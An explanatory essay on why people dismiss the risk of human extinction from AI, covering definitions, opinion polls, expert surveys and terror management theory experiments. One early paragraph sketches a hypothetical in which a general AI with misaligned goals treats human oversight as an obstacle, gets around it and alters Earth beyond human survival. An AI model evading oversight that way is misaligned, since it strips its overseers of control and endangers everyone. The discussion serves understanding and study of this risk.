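# The psychology of dismissing human extinction risk from AI

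## What counts as dismissing the risk of extinction from AI?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI systems will kill every human being. Researchers disagree widely about how large that chance is. Many people who hear of the risk laugh, change the subject, or agree that it sounds bad and carry on as before, without ever disputing how large it is. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early psychological account of these reactions in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), and other writers have since proposed other explanations, such as fear of death and the way people handle large numbers.

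Dismissing a risk means rejecting it, ignoring it or giving it little weight without considering the case for it. Someone who has gone through the argument and found it weak is disagreeing with it, not dismissing it. A psychologist who counts that person as a dismisser will end up treating an opinion as a sign of a psychological problem.

### Extinction risk and existential risk

People often use "extinction" interchangeably with broader terms, but it has a narrower meaning. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. A disaster that kills most people but leaves survivors who can rebuild is a near-extinction.

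"Existential risk" is a broader term than "extinction risk". The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in *Existential Risks* (2002), and the standard definition comes from his later paper *Existential Risk*. It covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for a desirable future. A world in which humans live on indefinitely under machines they cannot overrule could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that physics makes humanity's eventual extinction inevitable, so the catastrophe lies in extinction being premature.

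Public discussion blurs the line between extinction and other disasters. Insiders often quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Expert surveys use other thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is far short of extinction. So a person who scoffs at extinction may still worry a lot about losing control, and two people who quote the same p(doom) may have different outcomes in mind.

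The most discussed argument that AI could cause human extinction starts from artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Suppose such a system acts on its own, plans better than people do, and has goals that differ somewhat from the ones its makers intended. It might then treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it. Through indifference rather than malice, it might also pursue its goals in ways that alter the Earth's environment too much for people to survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who sets out this scenario, adds that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

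### Five responses

Some people think the probability of extinction from AI is close to zero, often because one consideration seems to settle the matter. A typical example is the claim that "we can always just turn off our AI's if they behave badly". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that AI experts who were less familiar with technical safety concepts agreed with this statement more often. Writers usually explain such beliefs as an error in judging unprecedented events. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall examples, as Yudkowsky notes, and nobody can recall an extinction of humanity. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, also points to "normalcy bias", the expectation that life will carry on much as before, in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*.

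Avoiding the thought is different, because the person never arrives at an estimate. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who helps people working on AI safety, describe seeing this in their published conversation *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*. Meindertsma keeps meeting people who concede the point but say they would rather not look into it further because it sounds so bad. Ivanov's mother said she wanted to believe he was wrong. The proposed mechanism is fear, especially fear of death. The most developed version of this explanation is terror management theory, which holds that people keep their fear of death in check by defending their cultural worldview and their self-esteem. Not every lapse of attention needs such an explanation, though. A contributor to the online discussion *AI risks slip out of mind* reports that after a week or two away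 from the subject, they start thinking again that everything will be fine.

A third group gives the risk low priority. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, belonged to it for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls that before 2023 he thought existential concerns deserved attention but would matter only in a distant future, and that he was glad somebody else was studying safety. The psychological explanation usually suggested is that people have weak intuitions about extinction. People's concern about a harm barely grows with the number of people it affects (scope insensitivity), so eight billion deaths seem hardly worse than a much smaller disaster.

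Giving the risk low priority is also the response outsiders can most easily misread, because a person can have an argument for it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one such case, the "argument from human frailty". According to this argument, reckless, unwise or malicious people are a far more urgent danger than a machine takeover, and measures against their failings would prevent the same catastrophes. Anyone who gives extinction low priority for that reason has considered the risk, whether rightly or wrongly.

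Some people agree that the risk is real but do not act on it. Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for about seven years without feeling scared, and had decided not to spend his time on it. That changed only after he saw GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, and pictured how things might go wrong in his own life. For about two months afterwards, he cried every few days. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio says he knew the safety arguments from books and conversations but took them seriously only when he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild.

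This gap between belief and action has several proposed explanations. One is powerlessness, the sense that nothing an ordinary person does could reduce the threat. Yudkowsky suggests the bystander effect, in which each person looks for signs of alarm, sees everyone else looking calm, and does nothing. Meindertsma's own explanation is compartmentalisation, or keeping a belief separate from one's feelings. He adds that a talent for thinking calmly about dreadful hypotheticals may help people accept the argument but also keep them from feeling its conclusion.

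Finally, some people reject the argument after examining it, which is not dismissal in the sense defined above. The clearest example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Over eight weeks the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. They expected the world to keep changing slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning about the future. The project shows that some people reject the argument after careful thought, but not how common they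 are, because it had only 22 participants and the organisers picked them for their disagreement.

One person can give several of these responses at once. Bengio remembers believing that human-level AI was decades to centuries away, ranking the danger low for that reason, and also "looking the other way". If a pollster had asked him in 2020 whether he was worried and he had just said "no", the pollster would have learned none of this.

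### Where the psychological explanations came from

Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky had first shared the draft with a friendly audience in June 2006, when he sent it to mailing lists for transhumanists and AI enthusiasts in an email headed *Two draft papers* (2006). Most of the chapter surveys research on heuristics, the mental shortcuts that usually give decent answers quickly, and biases, the predictable errors that these shortcuts sometimes cause. Towards the end, Yudkowsky addresses a question people had asked him: if an existential risk is real, why aren't more people doing something about it? He goes through the biases as possible answers and adds one that is closer to motivated reasoning. The prospect of extinction is so unpleasant that people may search much harder for arguments that humanity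 will survive than for arguments that it won't.

None of the experiments Yudkowsky cites concerned extinction. They dealt with subjects such as flood insurance, drowning birds and student theses, and he says that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. His most striking observation is that people who would be horrified by a child's cancer calmly discuss the end of the species, but he labels this an anecdote. He also argues that biases can mislead his own side, because detailed disaster stories feel more probable than they are and films influence forecasts. He calls his own earlier prediction, a 90% chance of artificial intelligence between 2005 and 2025, "complete gibberish". He closes the chapter by warning readers to refute an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing the opponent's biases.

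Others were already using the psychology of bias to explain belief in catastrophe rather than dismissal of it. At the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford, James Hughes gave a talk on "millennialist" biases, the habits of thought that go with expecting an apocalypse or a golden age.

In 2018, an AI safety researcher drafted a narrower list for a technical research agenda, covering the biases of developers rather than the public. Engineers might overrate their control over a system, grow fond of it just because it was familiar, stick with a failing design because they had already invested in it, or assume that bad outcomes happen to other teams. The researcher chose effects that had held up in repeated experiments, because many famous results in psychology had not. A prospective co-author asked for the passage to be removed, fearing that academic AI researchers knew too little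 cognitive science to accept it. It became public only after May 2023.

By then ChatGPT had brought the subject to a much larger audience, and campaigners and therapists took up the question. PauseAI sorts the obstacles by stage. People struggle first to raise the subject, then to believe the warning, then to follow the technical argument, and finally to act. This is a useful way to organise hypotheses, but PauseAI presents them as settled explanations because it assumes that "the correct explanation is that AI is in fact dangerous". A writer who takes that for granted starts to see every alternative view as a way of seeking comfort.

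Most of the people who wrote this literature already thought the risk was serious. Meindertsma and Ivanov both call themselves "AI doomers", and they concede in their introduction that two sceptics discussing the delusions of doomers would probably find plenty to talk about. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how speakers argue about AI risk, records two proposed explanations for alarm about AI: that a century of robot fiction has taught the public to expect a takeover, and that existential warnings express the status anxiety of prominent men in science. Bengio asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

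First-person accounts also need some care. Bengio and Meindertsma both changed their minds and then said they had previously avoided thinking about the risk. They may well be right, and they knew their own thoughts better than anyone else did. But people who considered the argument and remained unconvinced rarely write essays about it, so the published accounts overrepresent avoidance.

### How to read the experiments

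Testing these ideas takes experiments. Suppose a psychologist suspects that thoughts of death make people play down the danger from AI. She recruits 100 volunteers and uses chance to assign 50 to write about their own death and 50 to write about dental pain, a method called random assignment. The two groups should differ at the outset only by luck, so a large difference afterwards probably comes from the writing task.

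Everyone then rates the danger of extinction from AI on a scale from 0 to 10. The dental-pain group averages 5, the death group averages 4, and in both groups the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers around the average) is 2. The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by that spread: (5 − 4) / 2 = 0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Some report *g* instead, which is *d* with a slight correction for small samples. Others report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size the conversions are:

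r = d / √(d² + 4)  and  d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

A *d* of 0.5 thus corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24, which is a modest effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who wrote about death would give the lower rating about 64% of the time.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. "Detects" usually means that the result is statistically significant, which means that if there were no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. With 50 people in each group, the psychologist has about a 70% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5, but only about a 17% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2. To reach the usual target of 80%, she would need 64 people per group for an effect of 0.5 and 394 per group for an effect of 0.2.

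Low statistical power does more damage when combined with publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published and null results to go unpublished. With groups of 50, a difference needs a *d* of about 0.4 to be significant. So if the true effect is 0.2 and journals accept only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate will be at least double the true effect, and averaging the estimates will not correct this.

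Preregistration guards against a different problem. Researchers who can choose among outcomes and analyses after seeing the data will often find one that seems to support their hypothesis. To prevent this, they file their hypothesis, sample size and analysis plan before collecting any data. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, preregistered two American studies with 6,181 participants in total. The studies tested three competing hypotheses about political ideology and people's willingness to update their beliefs on evidence.

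Replication means running a study again with new participants to see whether the effect returns. How much a failed replication counts against the effect depends on its statistical power. If the true effect is 0.2, a replication with 50 people per group will miss it about five times in six, so finding nothing is very weak evidence against the effect. Finding nothing with several hundred people per group is much stronger evidence.

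## Do people disbelieve the risk, or believe it and set it aside?

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The pollsters questioned 1,202 people, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

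If these answers are taken at face value, few people simply disbelieve the risk. But other recent polls give much lower figures, and much of the difference comes from how the questions are worded.

### Five ways of asking

Yahoo News and the polling company YouGov ran a survey in October 2025. The original results sheet, Yahoo/YouGov (2025), gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* lists the statements about AI that people rated for likelihood. POLITICO and the pollster Public First asked about the size of the risk in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) breaks down the answers. YouGov (2023) asked about the end of the human race, and YouGov has since repeated the question. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* presents the magazine's own poll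 of registered voters.

| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, 1,202 US adults | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| POLITICO/Public First | 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
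| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov | 20 November 2023, 1,989 US adults | How concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth" | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

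Fewer people agree when the claim is stronger. AI could threaten human survival without causing extinction, and a "moderate" risk may be far below 50%. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean the collapse of civilisation rather than the death of everyone. Only the last two questions plainly describe extinction, and when The Argument asked whether that was likely, about a quarter of voters agreed. News reports often omit these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented the POLITICO result as a measure of fear, although the question was about the size of the risk, and 26 of the 63 points came from people who called it moderate.

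People can take the word "concerned" in two ways. Some will report how much the danger worries them given how likely they think it is, and others how bad it would be if it happened. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sincerely say "very concerned". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is probably right, but only in the weak sense that they think the chance is above zero.

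The word "likely" is also ambiguous. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the sample called both outcomes likely. Some of these people may not have noticed the tension. Others may have used "somewhat likely" to mean "could well happen", which would make their answers consistent. If so, the 53% who called it likely that AI will destroy humanity may include many who would put the chance well below half.

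People who worry about survival may also be thinking of a different danger from the one AI safety researchers describe. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So some of the 73% could be very worried about misuse and still think a machine takeover is science fiction.

### The study that found little fear of an apocalypse

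*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, March 2026) reported what looks like the opposite result. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano had surveyed 402 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". Guingrich and Graziano concluded that "extreme, negative p(doom) attitudes are not the norm".

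The headline was new, but the data came from June 2023. YouGov's question from November of that year also found only a minority concerned, so the two sources agree about 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity then rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Part of the gap between the two headlines therefore reflects growing worry among liberals.

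Timing doesn't explain the whole gap between the two polls, since even the liberals in YouGov's September 2026 figures were 12 points less concerned than Quinnipiac's whole sample that month. Wording probably accounts for much of the difference, because Quinnipiac's "potentially threaten" is a weaker claim than YouGov's "cause the end". The polling methods also differ. YouGov surveys members of its online panel and lets them answer "not sure", which 11% did in 2023, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion.

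The statements in Guingrich and Graziano's survey also express stronger worry. A person who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival might well disagree with "I worry that AI will take over the world". Quinnipiac's "very concerned" group is arguably the better comparison, and at 38% it is also a minority, so both headline results could be true of the same public at the same time. Half of Guingrich and Graziano's participants also chatted with a bot for at least ten minutes before answering, which may have made AI seem more harmless.

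Polls of people who chose to join a panel can also be badly misleading, so Roser leaves them out. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Roser compares five surveys from 2026, each with a random sample of between 1,320 and 3,488 adults. In all five, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society, and 2% called it extremely good.

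These five surveys measure general feelings about AI, which are a poor guide to beliefs about extinction. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that the share of Americans who are "more concerned than excited" rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% until June 2026. Over roughly the same period, liberals' concern about the end of humanity rose by 19 points.

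### The probabilities people give

Asking for a number removes some of this vagueness. In an earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 15% (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*). The most common answer was around 1%, however, so a large group thought extinction very unlikely.

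AI researchers give lower figures. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose full results appeared in a journal in 2025, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares their answers with those of AI models. The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The question covered more than extinction, so the researchers' median for extinction alone should be no higher than 5%. These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

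Judging by the medians, the American public thinks extinction from AI is more likely than AI researchers do, which makes it hard to describe the public as being in denial. But the public's estimates are unreliable. In the studies by Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin discussed below, Americans' median estimate for extinction this century from any cause was 5%. The risk from AI alone cannot exceed the risk from all causes, yet the median for AI in the other survey was three times as high. The samples differed, and naming a particular cause may push estimates up. Either way, few people seem to have a settled probability in mind that a pollster could record.

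Many people also doubt the argument's premise that AI will come to outperform humans. In a spring survey of 1,099 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026), 26% thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and only 28% expected it to be better in ten years. For running a business, the figures were 12% now and 14% in a decade. Most of these people expect AI to stay roughly where it is. If they are calm about extinction, the simplest explanation is that they do not expect the technology that might cause it, at least not soon.

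### Concern without priority

People are less likely to name AI as an extinction risk when they aren't given a list that includes it. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. A year earlier, YouGov had given the British public a list to choose from, and 17% picked AI.

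Most people in the written survey gave three answers, while people choosing from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two on average, so every risk should score lower on the list. Climate change did, at 38%, but AI scored higher. Elsey and Moss offer two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or they may think of it and worry about looking silly.

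A similar gap appears when voters rank political issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% said extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI could wipe out humanity but left it out of their top two, so about 2% must have both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. Roughly 7% of those who expect extinction therefore put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats it as a leading issue.

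The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because each voter could name only two issues, and someone who puts AI third may care a lot about it. Still, the issues that ranked above AI are familiar. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) covers Pew's May survey. In late October, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war topped voters' priorities in Gallup's polling. SmarterArticles adds that AI was not among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March survey, and treats this as evidence that people do not volunteer it as a worry. The evidence is weak, because people cannot choose a problem that the pollster leaves off the list.

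Events in 2026 could easily have pushed AI up the rankings. On 8 September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning about superintelligence. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. SmarterArticles describes how the news spread around the world and says that belief in the danger "rose on cue". It compares the 63% in the POLITICO poll with the earlier 53% from Yahoo/YouGov, but the two polls asked different questions.

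A question asked more than once would be better evidence. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%. That question is not about extinction, but the result suggests that the September warnings did not make people more negative about AI in general. AI was also not among the top three issues in Gallup's October ranking. It may still have risen from a low position to a middling one, but The Argument's poll cannot show whether it did, because it came before the warnings.

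Worry about AI also seems fairly mild and distant. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, people could choose any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and only 23% "scared". While 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, just 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot. Extinction would drastically affect everyone's life, so most of these people cannot have had it in mind when they answered. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 84% who were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on personal privacy.

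Most people support measures against the danger when pollsters propose them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked about the pace of AI, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But agreeing with a pollster takes almost no effort. When PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, marched through London in February 2026, about 300 people came, and PauseAI called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. Turnout is a demanding measure of commitment, since few people march about anything, but it does show how small the committed group was.

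SmarterArticles also describes it as strange that people fear AI but keep using chatbots. This is weaker evidence of a gap between belief and action. Worried people have little reason to stop, since one person giving up chatbots does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. In an older YouGov poll, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them.

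### How likely would extinction have to be?

Perhaps people set the risk aside because they think it is too small to be the top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola, Lewis and Goodwin, reports five studies of how people weigh extinction against other problems, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The studies covered extinction from all causes, so their results apply to AI only indirectly.

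Participants considered preventing human extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources than it gets, but they saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be around 30% before preventing it became the very highest priority. An earlier version of the paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, specifies that both medians come from the American participants.

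Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities with interventions that appealed to people's reasoning. The interventions had little success, and the researchers describe judgments about the relative importance of preventing extinction as "relatively fixed". If people ranked extinction low only because they had never stopped to think about it, the interventions should have changed their judgments more. But the result does not show that the judgments are unreasonable, because people who had already reached a considered view would also be hard to persuade.

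The 30% threshold helps explain the polls. An American with typical views could learn what AI researchers believe, adopt their median estimate of 5% or even their mean of 16%, and still put something else first, because both numbers are well below 30%. On this account, people who believe in the risk but set it aside are acting consistently with their own standard.

There are arguments for and against this standard. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who might have lived later, and few other problems come close to that. But priorities also depend on whether anything would help. A person who sees no way to reduce the risk could reasonably put money and effort into problems with known solutions. Someone who gives little moral weight to future generations also has less reason to rank extinction above everything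 else.

The 30% threshold doesn't fit well with the answers of voters who told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely. If "likely" means more than 30%, about half of these voters should put extinction first, but only about 7% put AI even in their top two issues. Some may have used the word loosely, as people seem to have done in the Yahoo/YouGov survey. Some may expect extinction in the distant future, or not see it as an election issue. Coleman and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical threshold, and people may be unable to predict their own reactions. Many who say they would put extinction first at 30% might find a reason not to once they believed the risk was that high.

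### Which responses are common?

Of the five responses to the risk, giving it low priority is the one most clearly shown to be common. Polls consistently find that many more people voice concern than rank AI near the top of their priorities, even among voters who think extinction is likely. Agreeing without acting is probably about as common, although there is much less evidence about what people do than about what they say in polls.

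A substantial minority of people put the chance close to zero. In Quinnipiac's poll 11% were not concerned at all, as were 23% in YouGov's 2023 poll, and the most common estimate in the Rethink Priorities survey was about 1%. An estimate of 1% need not be dismissive, since the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project still gave a lower figure after long study.

Polls are bad at detecting avoidance, because someone who would rather not think about extinction can answer "somewhat concerned" and move on. The British results would make sense if some people avoided thinking about AI until they saw it on a list, but embarrassment or unfamiliarity would explain them just as well. So the polls don't show how common avoidance is, and avoidance is the response that theories about fear of death are best suited to explain.

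Few people have studied the argument for extinction risk, so almost certainly few have rejected or accepted it after careful study. Most of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned have probably never worked through the argument, and their concern may be no better informed than other people's indifference.

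## How could fear of death make people dismiss a warning of extinction?

Psychologists have a detailed theory of why someone might avoid thinking about extinction, though polls can't measure how many people do. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, all Americans, set out this theory, called terror management theory, in 1986. They took its central idea from the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker, whose best-known book is *The Denial of Death* (1973).

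Humans have an instinct to stay alive but are intelligent enough to know that they will die. As Wright (2024) explains in *Memento Mori*, Becker believed that this knowledge is too terrifying to face and that people therefore find ways to protect themselves from it.

Culture provides most of the protection against the fear of death. Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski argue in *Tales from the Crypt* that people need shared beliefs that make the world seem stable and meaningful, standards for judging their own worth, and a promise that those who meet the standards will be safe and in some way outlast death. A cultural worldview supplies all three. Self-esteem is the sense of meeting the standards, and without it the worldview gives little comfort, because it promises safety only to those who meet them.

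The promise of immortality can be literal or symbolic. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives heaven, reincarnation and joining ancestral spirits as examples of literal immortality. Symbolic immortality comes from contributing to something that will outlast oneself, such as a family, a nation or other people's memories. A teacher who doesn't believe in an afterlife might find comfort in thinking that her former pupils will remember her.

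Nobody can prove that heaven exists or that their nation deserves admiration, so people rely on others to share their beliefs, and a critic weakens that support. In *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (1989), Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues therefore predicted that people who had just thought about death would be kinder to those who upheld their values and harsher to those who violated them.

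### Conscious and unconscious thoughts of death

In 1999 Pyszczynski and colleagues divided the defences into two kinds. Proximal defences deal with conscious thoughts of death. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* gives the examples of turning off a news report about the death toll and telling oneself "I'm not in a high risk group". People may also tell themselves that death is a problem for the distant future. Some proximal defences reduce the danger itself. Wright cites a 2003 experiment in which people who had just thought about death were more likely to say they intended to exercise.

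Distal defences begin once thoughts of death have left a person's awareness but still come to mind easily. The person defends their worldview or tries to raise their self-esteem, and neither response needs a logical connection with death. For example, a man who worries about cancer at breakfast might defend his country unusually fiercely at lunch without connecting the two.

The main evidence that fear of death can affect people unconsciously comes from three experiments in *Subliminal Exposure to Death-Related Stimuli Increases Defense of the Cultural Worldview*. Participants saw death-related words too briefly to notice them, and afterwards rated people who praised their worldview more favorably and people who challenged it less favorably. The timing of the effect is less certain. If people first suppress thoughts of death, those thoughts should come to mind most easily after a delay, but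 *Registered Replication Report* (Rife and colleagues, 2025) found a larger increase in death-related thoughts when there was no delay.

Suppose a woman hears a radio interview about extinction from AI. She might turn it off, or decide that AI that dangerous is a century away. Both would be proximal defences and would count as dismissing the risk. Later that day, when she is no longer thinking about the interview, she might defend her church or political party more fiercely than usual. That would be a distal defence, but it would affect her view of AI only if her religion or politics had something to do with AI.

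### The standard experiment

Most experiments on the theory follow the same few steps. A 1994 study by Greenberg and colleagues is a typical example, and Howard, Alvarez and colleagues describe the procedure in *When American college students contemplate their eventual death, how pro-US are they?*

Participants usually believe they are in a personality study. Half of them, chosen at random, describe "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you" and say what they think will happen to them physically as they die and afterwards. The other half answer similar questions about a different subject. Howard and colleagues used watching television, but many researchers prefer dental pain, which is unpleasant but not deadly. If the death group then behaves differently from a dental-pain group, unpleasantness alone is unlikely to be the reason.

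Participants then do another task, such as filling in a mood questionnaire or reading a short story, to give thoughts of death time to fade from awareness. Next, they read two essays supposedly written by foreigners. One praises the United States for its freedom and safety, while the other criticises its inequality and the self-centredness of Americans. Participants rate how likeable, intelligent and knowledgeable each author is.

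The researchers combine the ratings into a single score for how much each participant favours the pro-American author. Suppose the control group gives that author an average of 6 out of 9 and the critic 5, while the death group gives them 7 and 4. The control group favours the pro-American author by 1 point and the death group by 3, so writing about death increased favouritism by 2 points.

Greenberg and colleagues found more favouritism among Americans who had written about death. Howard and colleagues didn't reproduce the result with 98 students, and larger replications have also raised doubts. Wright notes that even in the original research, people who had to explore their feelings about death more deeply showed no significant change. This makes the theory harder to apply to AI, because considering a serious warning of extinction means thinking about death at some length.

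### The judges who set bail

The first published experiments used a different measure. Rosenblatt and colleagues gave 22 municipal court judges a packet of questionnaires, followed by a case file on a woman accused of prostitution. Half of the packets included the two questions about death. The judges who answered those questions set bail at $455 on average, while the others set it at $50.

The difference was statistically significant. If each group had 11 judges, it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.9, a large effect. But with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.8. If the true effect were 0.5, a medium effect, an experiment of this size would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

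Rosenblatt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 78 students and compared the third who disapproved of prostitution most with the third who disapproved least. Among the students who disapproved most, those who had written about death set bail at $414, against $78 for the rest. Among the more tolerant students, the figures were $146 and $118, not a reliable difference. Writing about death also made no difference to how students rated the experimenter, so a bad mood probably doesn't explain the result. In another experiment, students who had written about death recommended a larger reward for a woman who had helped the police catch a violent mugger.

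If these results are right, thinking about death strengthens the values people already have, rather than making people harsher or more closed-minded in general. Its effect on someone who hears a warning about AI should therefore depend on what that person already believes.

### From the warning to its dismissal

The theory can explain why people dismiss the risk from AI only if the warning makes them think of their own death, those thoughts trigger a defence, and the defence is to reject the warning.

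The evidence that a warning of mass death makes people think of their own death is weak. In *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?*, Leung, Chew and Caltabiano (2024) had some of their 203 online participants imagine catching a new flu virus that killed either 1% or 0.02% of the people it infected. Others wrote about their own death or about dental pain. Everyone then completed word fragments such as "DE _ _", which can become "DEAD" or "DEED". The groups did not differ significantly in how many death-related words they produced, and even writing about one's own death had no significant effect. After a delay, people who had read about the deadlier virus produced an average of 2.00 death-related words, compared with 2.04 for people who had written about dental pain.

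Leung and colleagues then tried a more sensitive test with 163 new participants, measuring how quickly they recognised words on a screen. People who had read about the severe virus took an average of 496 milliseconds to recognise death-related words, while the dental-pain group took 546 (*d* = 0.53). The researchers concluded that severe pandemics do bring death to mind. But the virus group was also 48 milliseconds faster on positive words such as "kindness" and 46 milliseconds faster on threatening words such as "crisis", although the difference for threatening words was not statistically significant. The virus group may just have had quicker reactions. Leung and colleagues also discarded 372 of the 535 responses, mostly because of poor-quality answers or too many errors, so they could no longer rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

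A warning that AI could kill everyone is more plainly about death than a story about a virus that 99% of patients survive. But people know what it is like to be ill, while an argument about machines with the wrong goals may strike them as a discussion of technology. The warning could therefore make people think about death either more or less than the virus story does.

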